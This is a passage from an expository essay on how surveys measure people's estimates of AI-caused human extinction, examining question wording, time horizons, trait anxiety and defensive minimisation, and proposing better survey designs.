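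Participants in the 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters did distinguish catastrophe from extinction. The AI experts' median was 12% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 3% for extinction, while the superforecasters' medians were about 2% and 0.4%. Other expert figures are harder to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts thought that under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least about 85%. The risks surely overlap, but asking the experts for the overall probability would show whether they believe what their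 separate estimates imply.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The figures that newspapers quote most often for AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2022 and 2023 rounds put slightly different questions about extinction to different people, chosen at random. All of them asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

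| Cause and deadline in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | mean 15.7%, median 5% (149 people) | mean 16.2%, median 5% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | mean 20.5%, median 10% (162 people) | mean 19.4%, median 10% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | mean 14.4%, median 5% (655 people) |

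The question about losing control is narrower than the one about AI advances in general, because an AI that escapes control and ends humanity is one result of AI advances. Yet its answers had the higher mean and median in both years. Chance is unlikely to explain the 2023 gap in means, which was about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

Fear of uncontrollable machines could have raised the answers, as fear of terrorism may have done for flight insurance. Simply mentioning a mechanism could also have raised them, as with the invasion of Poland. Some researchers may have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI, in which case a higher answer would be coherent.

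The medians make the difference between the three wordings look larger than it was. The share of people who gave 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. Because people round, few answers lie between 5% and 10%, so a shift of a few percentage points that takes this share past half can double the median from 5% to 10%.

The same thing probably happened in the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. A quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, so the disagreement among respondents is much larger than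 any change between the rounds.

For another question in the 2023 survey, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad outcomes had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Extinction and permanent disempowerment ought to be among those outcomes, so their probability should be no higher. But the mean for extinction or disempowerment was between 14% and 19%, depending on the wording. Different samples cannot explain this gap, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms that nearly everyone answered both kinds of question. On a straightforward reading, some researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than all extremely bad outcomes combined.

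The answer format may explain this. Someone who gives 50% to extremely bad outcomes has to give less to good ones, but the extinction question asked only for a percentage, so a careless 50% there didn't lower any other answer. The extinction question also came at the end, when some people had just considered other dangers from AI. A commenter under *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* suggested another possibility, that some researchers might welcome humanity's loss of power and so not count it as extremely bad.

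Grace and her colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians. They use the subset rule to argue that if some people give 5% within a hundred years, the group must put the chance over all time at 5% or more. This is a sound inference about what researchers should believe, but the answers about losing control show that the numbers they give do not always follow the rule. The conclusion holds anyway, because the question without a deadline had a median of at least 5%.

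Researchers also gave inconsistent answers on much less frightening subjects. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of doing all *tasks* better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing all *occupations* only by 2116. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job. The answers also differed again with the way the question was asked. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when the questions fixed the probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they fixed the year and asked for a probability. Answers this loose could break the rules of probability even if fear of extinction played no part.

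Worry could still have raised the averages if worried people were more likely to take part. A Scientific American article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, suggested that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm, and only 15% of the invited researchers took it. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which depends heavily on the highest answers.

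### A hundred years or ever

The 2023 survey offers just one comparison of time horizons. The mean was 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% within a hundred years, a gap that chance could easily produce. Taken literally, the figures place almost nine-tenths of the danger from AI in the next century. That is reasonable, and another commenter in the same discussion thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a hundred years away. People who expect machines to outdo humans at everything by about 2047 should give nearly the same answer with a deadline of 2123 as with none.

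The researchers did respond to the horizon elsewhere in the survey. Their median probability that technological progress would speed up enormously within two years of machines surpassing people at every task was 20%, and within thirty years it was 80%. That gives an index of 7.2, whereas a constant hazard would give 15. Asking about extinction within ten years would have tested the researchers' forecasts much better.

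In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about two time horizons in a poll of 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The share was higher for the longer period, as it should be, so as a group the respondents were not simply reporting a fixed level of alarm.

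It is uncertain how far these figures should have moved. They are shares of people who crossed a verbal threshold, not probabilities, so the index does not apply. If "moderately likely" means 30% or more and the hazard is constant, a person who thinks extinction has a 7% chance within ten years would put it at 30% within fifty, and so would choose "moderately likely" only for the longer period. The rise from 9% to 22% would then mean that 13% of people put the ten-year chance between 7% and 30%. This is plausible, but so are many other patterns of belief.

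Rethink Priorities also asked how much AI worried people in their daily lives, because an earlier YouGov question about whether they were "concerned" that AI might end the human race could be read in several ways. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all. Worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job may be easier to imagine, and so to worry about, than the end of humanity.

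### Why a flat answer can be right

The index uses a constant hazard as the standard, but many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in one transition, when machines first become much more capable than people. They expect the danger to mostly pass if humanity gets through it.

Suppose two people think that this transition will happen within a century and that it carries a 12.5% chance of extinction. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it comes in the next ten years, so she should say 10% for ten years and 12.5% for a hundred, an index of 1.3. The other thinks there is a 10% chance that it comes so soon, so he should say 1.25% and 12.5%, an index of 10.6. They agree on how dangerous AI is, and may worry about it equally, but they expect the transition at different times. Evan Hubinger is concerned about self-improving systems in the near future, so if he gave 12%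 for the whole century, it would not count against his 10% for the decade.

A survey therefore has to ask when people expect the transition. If a respondent says 10% for both periods but gives only a 30% chance that the transition comes within ten years, her answers imply that an early transition has a one in three chance of killing everyone and that a later one has no chance of doing so. She may well think a rushed transition is more dangerous without thinking a later one is perfectly safe.

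Uncertainty about the hazard also lowers the index. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to pose no danger or to have a 20% chance of killing everyone in each decade. Her ten-year figure is 10% and her hundred-year figure is half of 89%, or about 45%. Her index is 5.6 even though both hazards she considers are constant, because each decade that humanity survives would be evidence that AI is harmless. The same happens when a survey averages the answers of people who disagree. An index of 5.6 calculated from those averages could come from a sample in which half believe in a steady danger and half in none, even if everyone takes the time horizon into account.

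Rounding distorts the index most when the probabilities are small. A person who believes 5% for a hundred years and 0.5% for ten has an index of 10. Rounding the smaller figure up to 1% lowers the index to 5.1, and rounding it down to 0 makes the index infinite. Low figures can also be as unresponsive to the time horizon as high ones. Somebody who gives 0.1% for both the next decade and the next century may be dismissing the subject rather than forecasting, unless he thinks the danger will be over by 2036.

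### Asking one person about both

When different people answer different wordings, random assignment ensures that the groups are alike on average, so a large gap shows that the wording mattered. It cannot show whether any individual contradicted herself, or whether the people with flat answers were the worried ones. Both require asking the same person more than once. A survey could ask for:

1. the chance that AI far more capable than people exists by the end of 2036, and by the end of 2126;
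2. the chance that AI causes human extinction by each date;
3. the chance that AI kills at least a million people by each date;
4. how worried the person is about each of the events in 2 and 3.

People who see both dates will try to be consistent. Somebody who has just written 10% for 2036 knows that she ought to write more for 2126, and may add a few points without having any view of the later decades. As with the questions on worry and likelihood, half the sample should see the questions for one date first and half the questions for the other. The two groups' first answers can then be compared without the influence of an earlier number, and the later answers show how each person responds once she has given one. The survey should also accept decimals.

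If stated probabilities express worry, then among people who expect the transition at the same time, the most worried should change their answers least when the time horizon changes. If worried and calm people are insensitive to the time horizon, as the forecasters were about Assad, and equally so, the problem is how people handle probabilities, and asking about worry will not help correct their figures.

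Carla, who wrote 10% for the next ten years as a warning, can pass the consistency check by writing 20% for 2126 without believing either number. Reminding her of the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash may reveal more. If she then lowers her ten-year figure to 1% but remains just as worried, her first answer was probably not a forecast.

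## Anxiety and other personal differences behind high estimates

Psychologists use the term trait anxiety for a lasting tendency to feel anxious about many things, as distinct from a passing state such as nerves before an interview. Temperament is not evidence about AI, so if anxious people give higher probabilities of catastrophe than calm people who know the same things about AI, part of the difference probably comes from temperament.

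Experiments that frighten people for a few minutes can't show whether an anxious temperament raises estimates, since trait anxiety may have influenced someone's judgment and choice of reading for decades. Researchers also can't assign temperaments at random, as they can newspaper stories, so a gap between the estimates of anxious and calm people could come from differences in what they know.

### Bad luck for oneself and for others

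In 1983 Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews reported that anxious and depressed patients rated bad events as more likely than other people did. The patients also thought such events were more likely to happen to them than to someone else. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception* (1987), Butler and Mathews studied 57 Oxford students, 31 of whom were four weeks away from a major examination. The students rated the likelihood of 48 good and bad events on a nine-point scale, then rated them again four weeks later. Half the events concerned the student, such as accidentally damaging a borrowed tape recorder, and half concerned another person.

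The students facing an examination were much more anxious the day before it, and compared with the other students, they had come to see bad events as more likely. Trait anxiety had a narrower effect. Students who scored high on it tended to think bad events more likely to happen to them and good events less likely, whether or not they had an examination. They rated other people's chances almost the same as calmer students did. Butler and Mathews suggest that anxious people have many memories of threats to themselves, which come to mind easily when they judge their own future.

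*Attentional Control and Estimation of the Probability of Positive and Negative Events* (Booth and Sharma, 2020) reports four studies of 857 students, most of them women. Trait anxiety correlated at between 0.41 and 0.49 with students' estimates of bad events in their own lives, such as being diagnosed with cancer or failing a course, and at about −0.5 with their estimates of good events. In one of the studies, 185 students also judged the same events for "Sam", a typical classmate. Their anxiety had almost no correlation (0.01) with their estimates of Sam's misfortunes.

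Human extinction would kill both the respondent and Sam. These results suggest that an anxious person will give a higher figure than a calm person if she thinks of extinction as her own death, but she may not if she thinks of it as something that happens to the world. A survey could test this by asking half its respondents for the chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036, and the other half for the chance that AI will kill them personally by then. If trait anxiety predicted only the answers about the respondent's own death, it would be a poor explanation for high estimates of extinction risk.

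### Floods, pills and nuclear weapons

Research on hazards in general has found much weaker links with anxiety. Bouyer, Bagdassarian and colleagues (2001), in *Personality Correlates of Risk Perception*, reviewed earlier studies, which disagreed on the direction of the link. More anxious people expected more damage from earthquakes and were slightly more inclined to expect a disaster at a nuclear power station, but they were no more likely to expect a nuclear waste disaster. Two studies of floods found links in opposite directions.

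The links were also weak. In the nuclear power study, the standardised weight was 0.03 for anxiety and 0.35 for sex. A standardised weight is the change in a rating, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.

Bouyer and her colleagues asked 363 people to rate a long list of hazards from 0 to 10 for the risk of serious illness, injury or death. They sorted the hazards into ten groups and measured both trait anxiety and how anxious people felt at the time. Trait anxiety predicted ratings for only one group, drugs such as sleeping pills and tranquillisers, which more anxious people rated as less risky. Bouyer and colleagues think this is because anxious people may take these drugs regularly. The result could also be due to chance, since ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one significant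 result about 40% of the time when no real effect exists.

Momentary anxiety predicted risk ratings for four groups of hazards, with weights of about 0.1. People who felt anxious saw more risk in three of the groups and less in the fourth, public transport and energy production. Neither kind of anxiety predicted ratings of weapons, the group closest to human extinction because it included nuclear and biological weapons. But the average rating for weapons was already 9 out of 10, which left anxious people little room to rate them higher.

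Bouyer and colleagues conclude that the ratings mainly reflect the hazards and not the raters' emotional state. Their five-question measure of trait anxiety is crude, so the true links between anxiety and the ratings may be somewhat stronger. Still, their results fit those on Sam's misfortunes. Anxious people seem to expect more harm to themselves without seeing the world as much more dangerous than other people do. If that holds for AI, trait anxiety should have only a small effect on a P(doom) that is really about humanity.

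### Worrying that AI will take over the world

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Princeton researchers Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano looked for a link between temperament and fear of AI. They recruited 402 US residents through Prolific in June 2023 (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Some, chosen at random, talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey. The researchers wrote their own scale of attitudes to AI, with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

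Most participants disagreed with these statements, and Guingrich and Graziano conclude that extreme negative attitudes are not the norm in the United States. They describe the sample as representative, but it included nobody over 65, and people who take paid online surveys are probably more familiar with technology than average. That matters because participants who were more familiar with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact.

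People who were more agreeable and more socially confident also had more favourable views. Lonelier people and those higher in neuroticism, a personality trait that includes proneness to anxiety, had less favourable views. This doesn't show that P(doom) depends partly on temperament, because the researchers measured extreme beliefs by agreement with statements about worry, not by asking for probabilities. Someone who worries about most things will tend to agree with a sentence that begins "I worry that", whatever probability she would give, and a calm person who would give a high probability could disagree with it. The study is therefore evidence that few Americans were very worried in mid-2023, but not that few of them would have given high probabilities.

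Other studies of personality and attitudes to AI disagree about neuroticism. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* reports that, among 253 Chinese medical students, those higher in neuroticism had less negative attitudes to AI, with a correlation of −0.26. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports the opposite for nursing students. The students may have been thinking about AI in hospitals rather than about extinction.

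No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people an anxiety questionnaire and also asked them for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a related study, *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) examined how fear of the moment when AI surpasses humans relates to attitudes towards AI in a sample of 159.

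Estimates reported without anxiety scores are easier to find, but they cannot show whether anxiety raises estimates. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the event began, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains some of the gap. People who go to an event about AI risk may be more anxious than average or may have read more about the subject, and comparing the two means cannot separate these explanations.

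### What a correlation of 0.2 can explain

If someone ran the missing study and found a correlation of 0.2 between trait anxiety and P(doom), anxiety would account for 4% of the variance in people's estimates (0.2² = 0.04).

To see what this means for the actual numbers, imagine a sample whose estimates run from 0.01% to 99%. The odds at the top are about 990,000 times the odds at the bottom. It is easier to work with log odds, which run from −9.2 to 4.6, a range of 13.8. If the log odds follow a bell curve and this range covers two standard deviations on either side of the average, one standard deviation is 13.8 / 4, or 3.45. With a correlation of 0.2, a person one standard deviation more anxious than another will on average have log odds higher by

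0.2 × 3.45 = 0.69

which doubles the odds. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation with anxiety | Share of variance | Odds multiplied by, per standard deviation of anxiety | Odds multiplied by, from very calm to very anxious (four standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.0 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 4.7 | 500 |
| 1 | 100% | 32 | 990,000 |

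The odds differ by a factor of 16 between the calmest and the most anxious people, but by a factor of 990,000 between the lowest and highest estimates. If everyone had average anxiety, the standard deviation of the log odds would fall only from 3.45 to 3.38, so people would disagree almost as much. Even the correlation of 0.45 that Booth and Sharma found for students' estimates of their own misfortunes would leave 80% of the variance unexplained. Temperament measured this way therefore cannot be the main reason why one person says 0.01% and another 99%.

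(Noise in the answers hides part of any link. If the anxiety and probability answers were as noisy as the fear and likelihood answers in Ferrer and colleagues' study, a measured 0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.29, or between 8% and 9% of the variance.)

Even if the correlation is weak across a population, anxiety could seriously distort a very anxious person's estimate. If anxiety caused the whole correlation, being two standard deviations more anxious than average would multiply a person's stated odds by four, raising an estimate of 3% to 11%. That is a slightly larger effect than worry had on Ben's figure.

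### The anxious group may be the accurate one

A link between anxiety and high estimates wouldn't show whether anxious people's estimates are too high or calm people's are too low. Anxious people tend to notice threats, so they may read more about how AI systems fail and give higher figures because they know more.

Anxious people may also use information about danger better. In *To risk or not to risk*, Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues tested 76 students drawn from the top and bottom thirds of a group of 1,134 on trait anxiety. On each trial, the shades of two coloured rectangles showed how likely a burst of noise was, from 20% to 100%, and how loud it would be, from 60 to 100 decibels. Students could spend a virtual coin to cancel the noise, but then had no coin for the next two trials, so it made sense to save the coin for noises that were both likely and loud.

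The anxious students matched their spending to the combined danger more closely than the calm ones did. Nobody in this experiment had to estimate an unknown probability, so the result doesn't show that anxious people would judge the chance of extinction better. But it is evidence against the idea that anxious people react the same way to every danger.

A high estimate may also cause anxiety. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, says that both a tendency to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes and warnings from prominent experts may reinforce fears about humanity's survival. Someone who came to believe in a 10% chance of extinction two years ago, and has slept badly since, may score high on an anxiety questionnaire, even one that asks how she generally feels. Researchers could avoid this problem by using anxiety scores from long-running surveys that measured people's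 personalities before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

To find out which group is wrong, researchers need events whose outcomes will soon be known. They could ask anxious and calm people how likely they are to fail an exam or lose their job within a year, and then count how often it happens. If events to which anxious people give 20% happen 10% of the time, while calm people's estimates are about right, researchers would have some reason to discount the anxious people's P(doom) as well. The inference would be weak, because Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on a track record on ordinary questions applies here too. Both groups may also be wrong about rare events. In a small questionnaire study, Nesse and Klaas (1994) found that patients with anxiety disorders and people without them both overestimated rare risks.

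### Other differences to hold constant

A study of anxiety and P(doom) would have to measure several other things about its respondents, most importantly their knowledge, because the test depends on people having the same information. Even specialists differ in what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A short quiz could measure respondents' knowledge if it covered reasons for both reassurance and alarm. If anxiety still predicted estimates among people with equal scores, knowledge would be a less likely explanation for the link.

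Sex can make anxiety and P(doom) correlate even if neither affects the other. Women tend to score higher than men on trait anxiety, and in most studies they also rate hazards as somewhat riskier. If sex correlated at 0.3 with anxiety and at 0.35 with P(doom), that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.1 (0.3 × 0.35) between anxiety and P(doom). The sex difference may be smaller for AI. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports that women scored 3.10 and men 2.95 on fear of a revolt by machines, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Age should also be accounted for, because it predicted ratings for nine of Bouyer and colleagues' ten groups of hazards, with older people giving higher ratings for some groups and lower ratings for others.

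Booth and Sharma's anxious students expected fewer good things as well as more bad ones, so a high P(doom) may come from general pessimism that has little to do with AI. To measure this pessimism, researchers could ask people for the chance of an asteroid disaster and the chance that AI helps to cure most cancers by 2036. But if anxiety makes people pessimistic, and pessimism raises their P(doom), then controlling for pessimism will hide the effect of anxiety. Researchers should therefore report the link between anxiety and P(doom) both with and without this control.

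Finally, some people give high estimates for everything. Students in Booth and Sharma's study who gave high estimates for their own misfortunes tended to give high ones for Sam's, with a correlation of 0.27, although anxiety was unrelated to the estimates for Sam. Researchers can detect this habit by asking about events that nobody fears or hopes for, such as whether the next world chess champion will be left-handed. If the people who give the highest estimates for extinction also give the highest estimates for these events, their P(doom) probably reflects how they use percentages more than it reflects anxiety.

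## Low estimates as a way of coping with fear

Fear can also lower an estimate. Someone who cannot bear the thought of extinction may look for reasons to dismiss it and come to believe that the chance is tiny. This is defensive minimization, or judging a threat to be smaller because thinking about it is distressing.

Suppose a fourth respondent, Dennis, writes 0.5%. With the same information, he would believe 3% if he were calm, so fear has cut his odds by a factor of about six. Like Ben with his 10%, Dennis believes his figure and would plan on it. In the equation for worry and belief, b is positive for Ben and negative for Dennis. A survey with equal numbers of Bens and Dennises might find no correlation between worry and probability even though worry had moved every answer. If Dennis's defence against fear works, he will also tell the researchers that he isn't worried.

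### Controlling the fear instead of the danger

Health campaigns often try to frighten people into looking after themselves, and some of them backfire. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why. A person who reads a warning first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she gives it no more thought. If it seems serious, she judges whether the remedy works and whether she could carry it out. She tries to control the danger as long as the remedy seems adequate, but once the threat seems greater than the remedy, she tries to control her fear instead. For example, someone who trusts sunscreen buys some, while someone who thinks it is too late to prevent skin cancer stops thinking about the disease.

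Few people can see anything they could personally do about AI extinction, so those who take the threat seriously should end up controlling their fear. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes a similar response to nuclear reactor accidents. She suggests that people who live next to a reactor may deny that an accident could happen, protest angrily, or ignore the reactor. Of these three groups, only the people in denial would give an accident a low probability.

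Witte cites several studies in which perceived threat and perceived remedy combined in this way to influence what people did, but the reactor example is only an illustration. The nearest data she gives come from a French poll taken near the Chinon and Civaux power stations after the Chernobyl accident. About 11% of people wanted information on the risk of an accident, 40% on measures to protect the public, and 43% on preventing accidents and on the effects of radiation. People seem to want to know about remedies more than odds, but the poll doesn't show that people without a remedy lower their estimates of the odds.

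### Picking holes in an unwelcome warning

Dennis may have read the arguments about AI closely and have detailed reasons for rejecting them. Experiments on coffee show how a threatening claim can prompt this kind of scrutiny. In 1987 Ziva Kunda gave people an article that linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease and described the disease as a forerunner of breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine believed the link less than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the disease hardly threatens, heavy and light consumers believed it equally. In 1992 Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken found the same difference between women who drank coffee and women who didn't. The coffee drinkers were also more critical of the parts of the article that linked caffeine to cancer.

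A low estimate of a risk may reflect evidence rather than fear. A woman who has drunk coffee for years and feels well has some evidence that other women lack. John Jemmott and his colleagues reduced this problem in 1986 by inventing an enzyme deficiency and telling some participants that they had it. Those participants rated it as less serious than the others did. But participants who felt healthy still had some reason to think the deficiency was mild.

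Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, found a better way to separate defence from belief. They gave the caffeine article to 60 women at Stanford, 28 of whom drank coffee. Afterwards, half the women filled in a questionnaire about the value that mattered most to them, such as religion or politics, and the other half about the one that mattered least. The idea was that thinking about a cherished value would make them feel secure enough to face bad news. All of them then rated how far they accepted the article's conclusions, on a nine-point scale:

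| | Questionnaire on least important value | Questionnaire on most important value |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee drinkers** | 4.15 | 7.23 |
| **Other women** | 6.22 | 5.81 |

A questionnaire about values contains no information about caffeine, so evidence from the women's own health can't explain why the coffee drinkers' answers rose by three points. The women who had thought about their most important value felt better about themselves, but their general mood was no different from the other women's. In a second experiment, sexually active students wrote about a value for five minutes and then watched an educational video on AIDS. Those who had written about their most important value saw themselves as at greater risk of HIV and bought condoms more often than those who had written about an unimportant one.

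Three points is a surprisingly large effect for such a small exercise, and each group had only about 14 coffee drinkers. Later caffeine experiments give some support to the direction of the effect. In the trial described in *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information*, a similar exercise made thoughts about the threat come to mind more readily for people the warning applied to. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing* reports that such people became less defensive when they thought again about the consequences.

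The results also don't show that the secure coffee drinkers were right. They accepted the article more than women who had nothing to fear from it, so the exercise may have done more than remove a defence. The article was also false, as the experimenter told everyone at the end, so the defensive women were closer to the truth.

In the debate about AI, the people who build it are most like the coffee drinkers. An engineer who accepts that her work has a 10% chance of killing everyone has to ask herself why she does it, which gives her a motive to find fault with the argument for that risk. Researchers could test for this motive by asking half of a group of such engineers to write about a value they care about before giving a probability. If those engineers gave higher figures than the rest, self-protection would be a likely reason for the others' low figures. This motive differs from dread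 of death, which engineers share with everybody else.

### Optimism about oneself

Neil Weinstein's research on unrealistic optimism seems to suggest that people usually err toward low estimates. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), he asked 258 students to compare their chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. They rated their own chances above average for good events, such as owning a home, and below average for bad ones, such as lung cancer, but a whole class cannot be safer than its own average. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me* records a 2020 replication of Weinstein's follow-up work that found a somewhat weaker version of the same pattern.

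Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique that borrows Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias at all could produce these answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give an example. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. Imagine that everybody knows their own future and answers on the usual scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get cancer circle +3. The other 94% are somewhat safer than average, so they circle −1. The average answer is

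0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

which looks like optimism, although every answer is correct. To balance the others, the 6% would have to circle a number above 15.

The same arithmetic predicts apparent pessimism about rare good events, which wishful thinking would not produce. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* reports this pessimism and attributes it to people focusing too much on their own chances and too little on everyone else's. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the probability of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

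Weinstein's students judged their luck against other people's. That comparison doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can be less likely than average to die in an event that kills everyone. Dennis might still think that humanity will be lucky, but he would have no similar group to compare humanity with.

### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in the 1960s. He noticed that some people closed down after great trauma and called this psychic numbing, which he described in an interview published by Michigan Public (2023) as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Kirkus Reviews (1967) describes the resulting book as his transcription and interpretation of the survivors' accounts.

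Lifton later applied the idea to Americans who had never seen a nuclear explosion. In Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, also an interview, he said that psychiatrists and theologians had worked to reduce Americans' fear of nuclear weapons, but that Americans would have tended towards numbing even without those efforts. This claim rests on clinical interpretation alone. He had no comparison group of Americans whom nobody had tried to reassure, and the interviews with survivors are little guide to Americans, whose experience was so different.

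Numbing also concerns feeling rather than probability. Somebody who has gone numb about AI could calmly put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and survey researchers might take her for a dispassionate forecaster. Numbing would lead to a low estimate only if she judged the danger by how much she felt, as people who use the affect heuristic do.

### What the studies of AI found

Research on denial of AI risk has barely begun. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance and public administration. Each person rated eight statements about AI from 1 to 10, read one of three invented disasters (a blackout, a bank algorithm that froze poor customers' accounts, and a leak of medical and financial data), and rated the statements again. Each then saw a related newspaper headline and rated the statements a third time. Average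 agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33 after the story, and was 3.67 after the headline. Support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42 after the story and stayed there after the headline.

Meier and colleagues had expected denial but mostly found resignation. People admitted the risks to jobs and privacy but saw nothing they could do about them. "Why expend the effort?" one participant asked. This fits poorly with Witte's model, since people who saw a threat and no remedy still admitted the threat. But the study had no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have guessed its purpose. None of the stories was about extinction, and nobody gave a probability. One of the eight statements was "I do not think AI poses any real threat to humanity", but it is not among the four for which they report a change.

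Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more confident that fear of death keeps people from facing AI risk. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview, and so minimise or reject the reminder. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective.

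To help campaigners, Trippenbach and colleagues measured how well messages mobilise the public, not how likely people think extinction is. A person may ignore a message about extinction just because she thinks extinction improbable, and the researchers cite polls in which most people do. They also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their experience, and neither explanation involves fear. Their own counterexample, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, supports the second explanation. It moved public opinion although its subject was mass death, which they attribute to many viewers remembering the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, unfamiliarity explains the public's indifference to AI extinction better than fear of death does.

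### Forecasts of exactly zero

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 7 of 163 people in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Six of the seven were superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind, which can look like a refusal to think about the subject.

Rounding explains the same data better than fear does. Ten of 161 forecasters gave zero for extinction by nuclear war, and 9 of 159 gave it for natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids. Both shares are slightly higher than the share for AI, so a special fear of AI is very unlikely to explain the zeros. A general fear of extinction could explain all of them, but forecasters may also just not have bothered to type a string of decimals. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low". If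 so, superforecasters would have given more zeros than other people because more of them held beliefs close enough to zero to round.

The form did not force anyone to round, since the smallest AI forecast above zero works out at about 1 in 100 billion by 2100. The organisers could have gone back to the seven forecasters who answered zero and asked whether the chance was above or below one in a million. Anyone who had rounded could have answered, and that answer would have replaced the zero.

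### Telling people that the danger can be controlled

A sharper test follows from Witte's model. If Dennis minimises the danger because he sees no remedy, credible news of a remedy should make it easier for him to admit how bad the danger would be without one. If he simply believes his 0.5%, the news gives him no reason to change it.

The question has to be about the danger without the remedy, because news of a remedy should lower anyone's overall estimate, and this can hide a defence against fear. Suppose three people each say 1%, then learn of a remedy that would remove nine-tenths of the danger, and think there is an even chance that the world will adopt it. Each person's overall estimate is then 55% of their estimate without the remedy.

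| | Chance without the remedy, before the news | Chance without the remedy, after the news | Overall chance, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | 1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| **Mild defence** | 1% | 1.8% | 0.99% |
| **Strong defence** | 1% | 4% | 2.2% |

The person with a mild defence has nearly doubled her estimate of the uncontrolled danger, but a survey that asked only for the overall chance would show almost no change.

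Researchers could ask, "Suppose nobody adds any safety measures to those in place today. What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036?" Respondents should be able to answer in decimals or as "1 in X".

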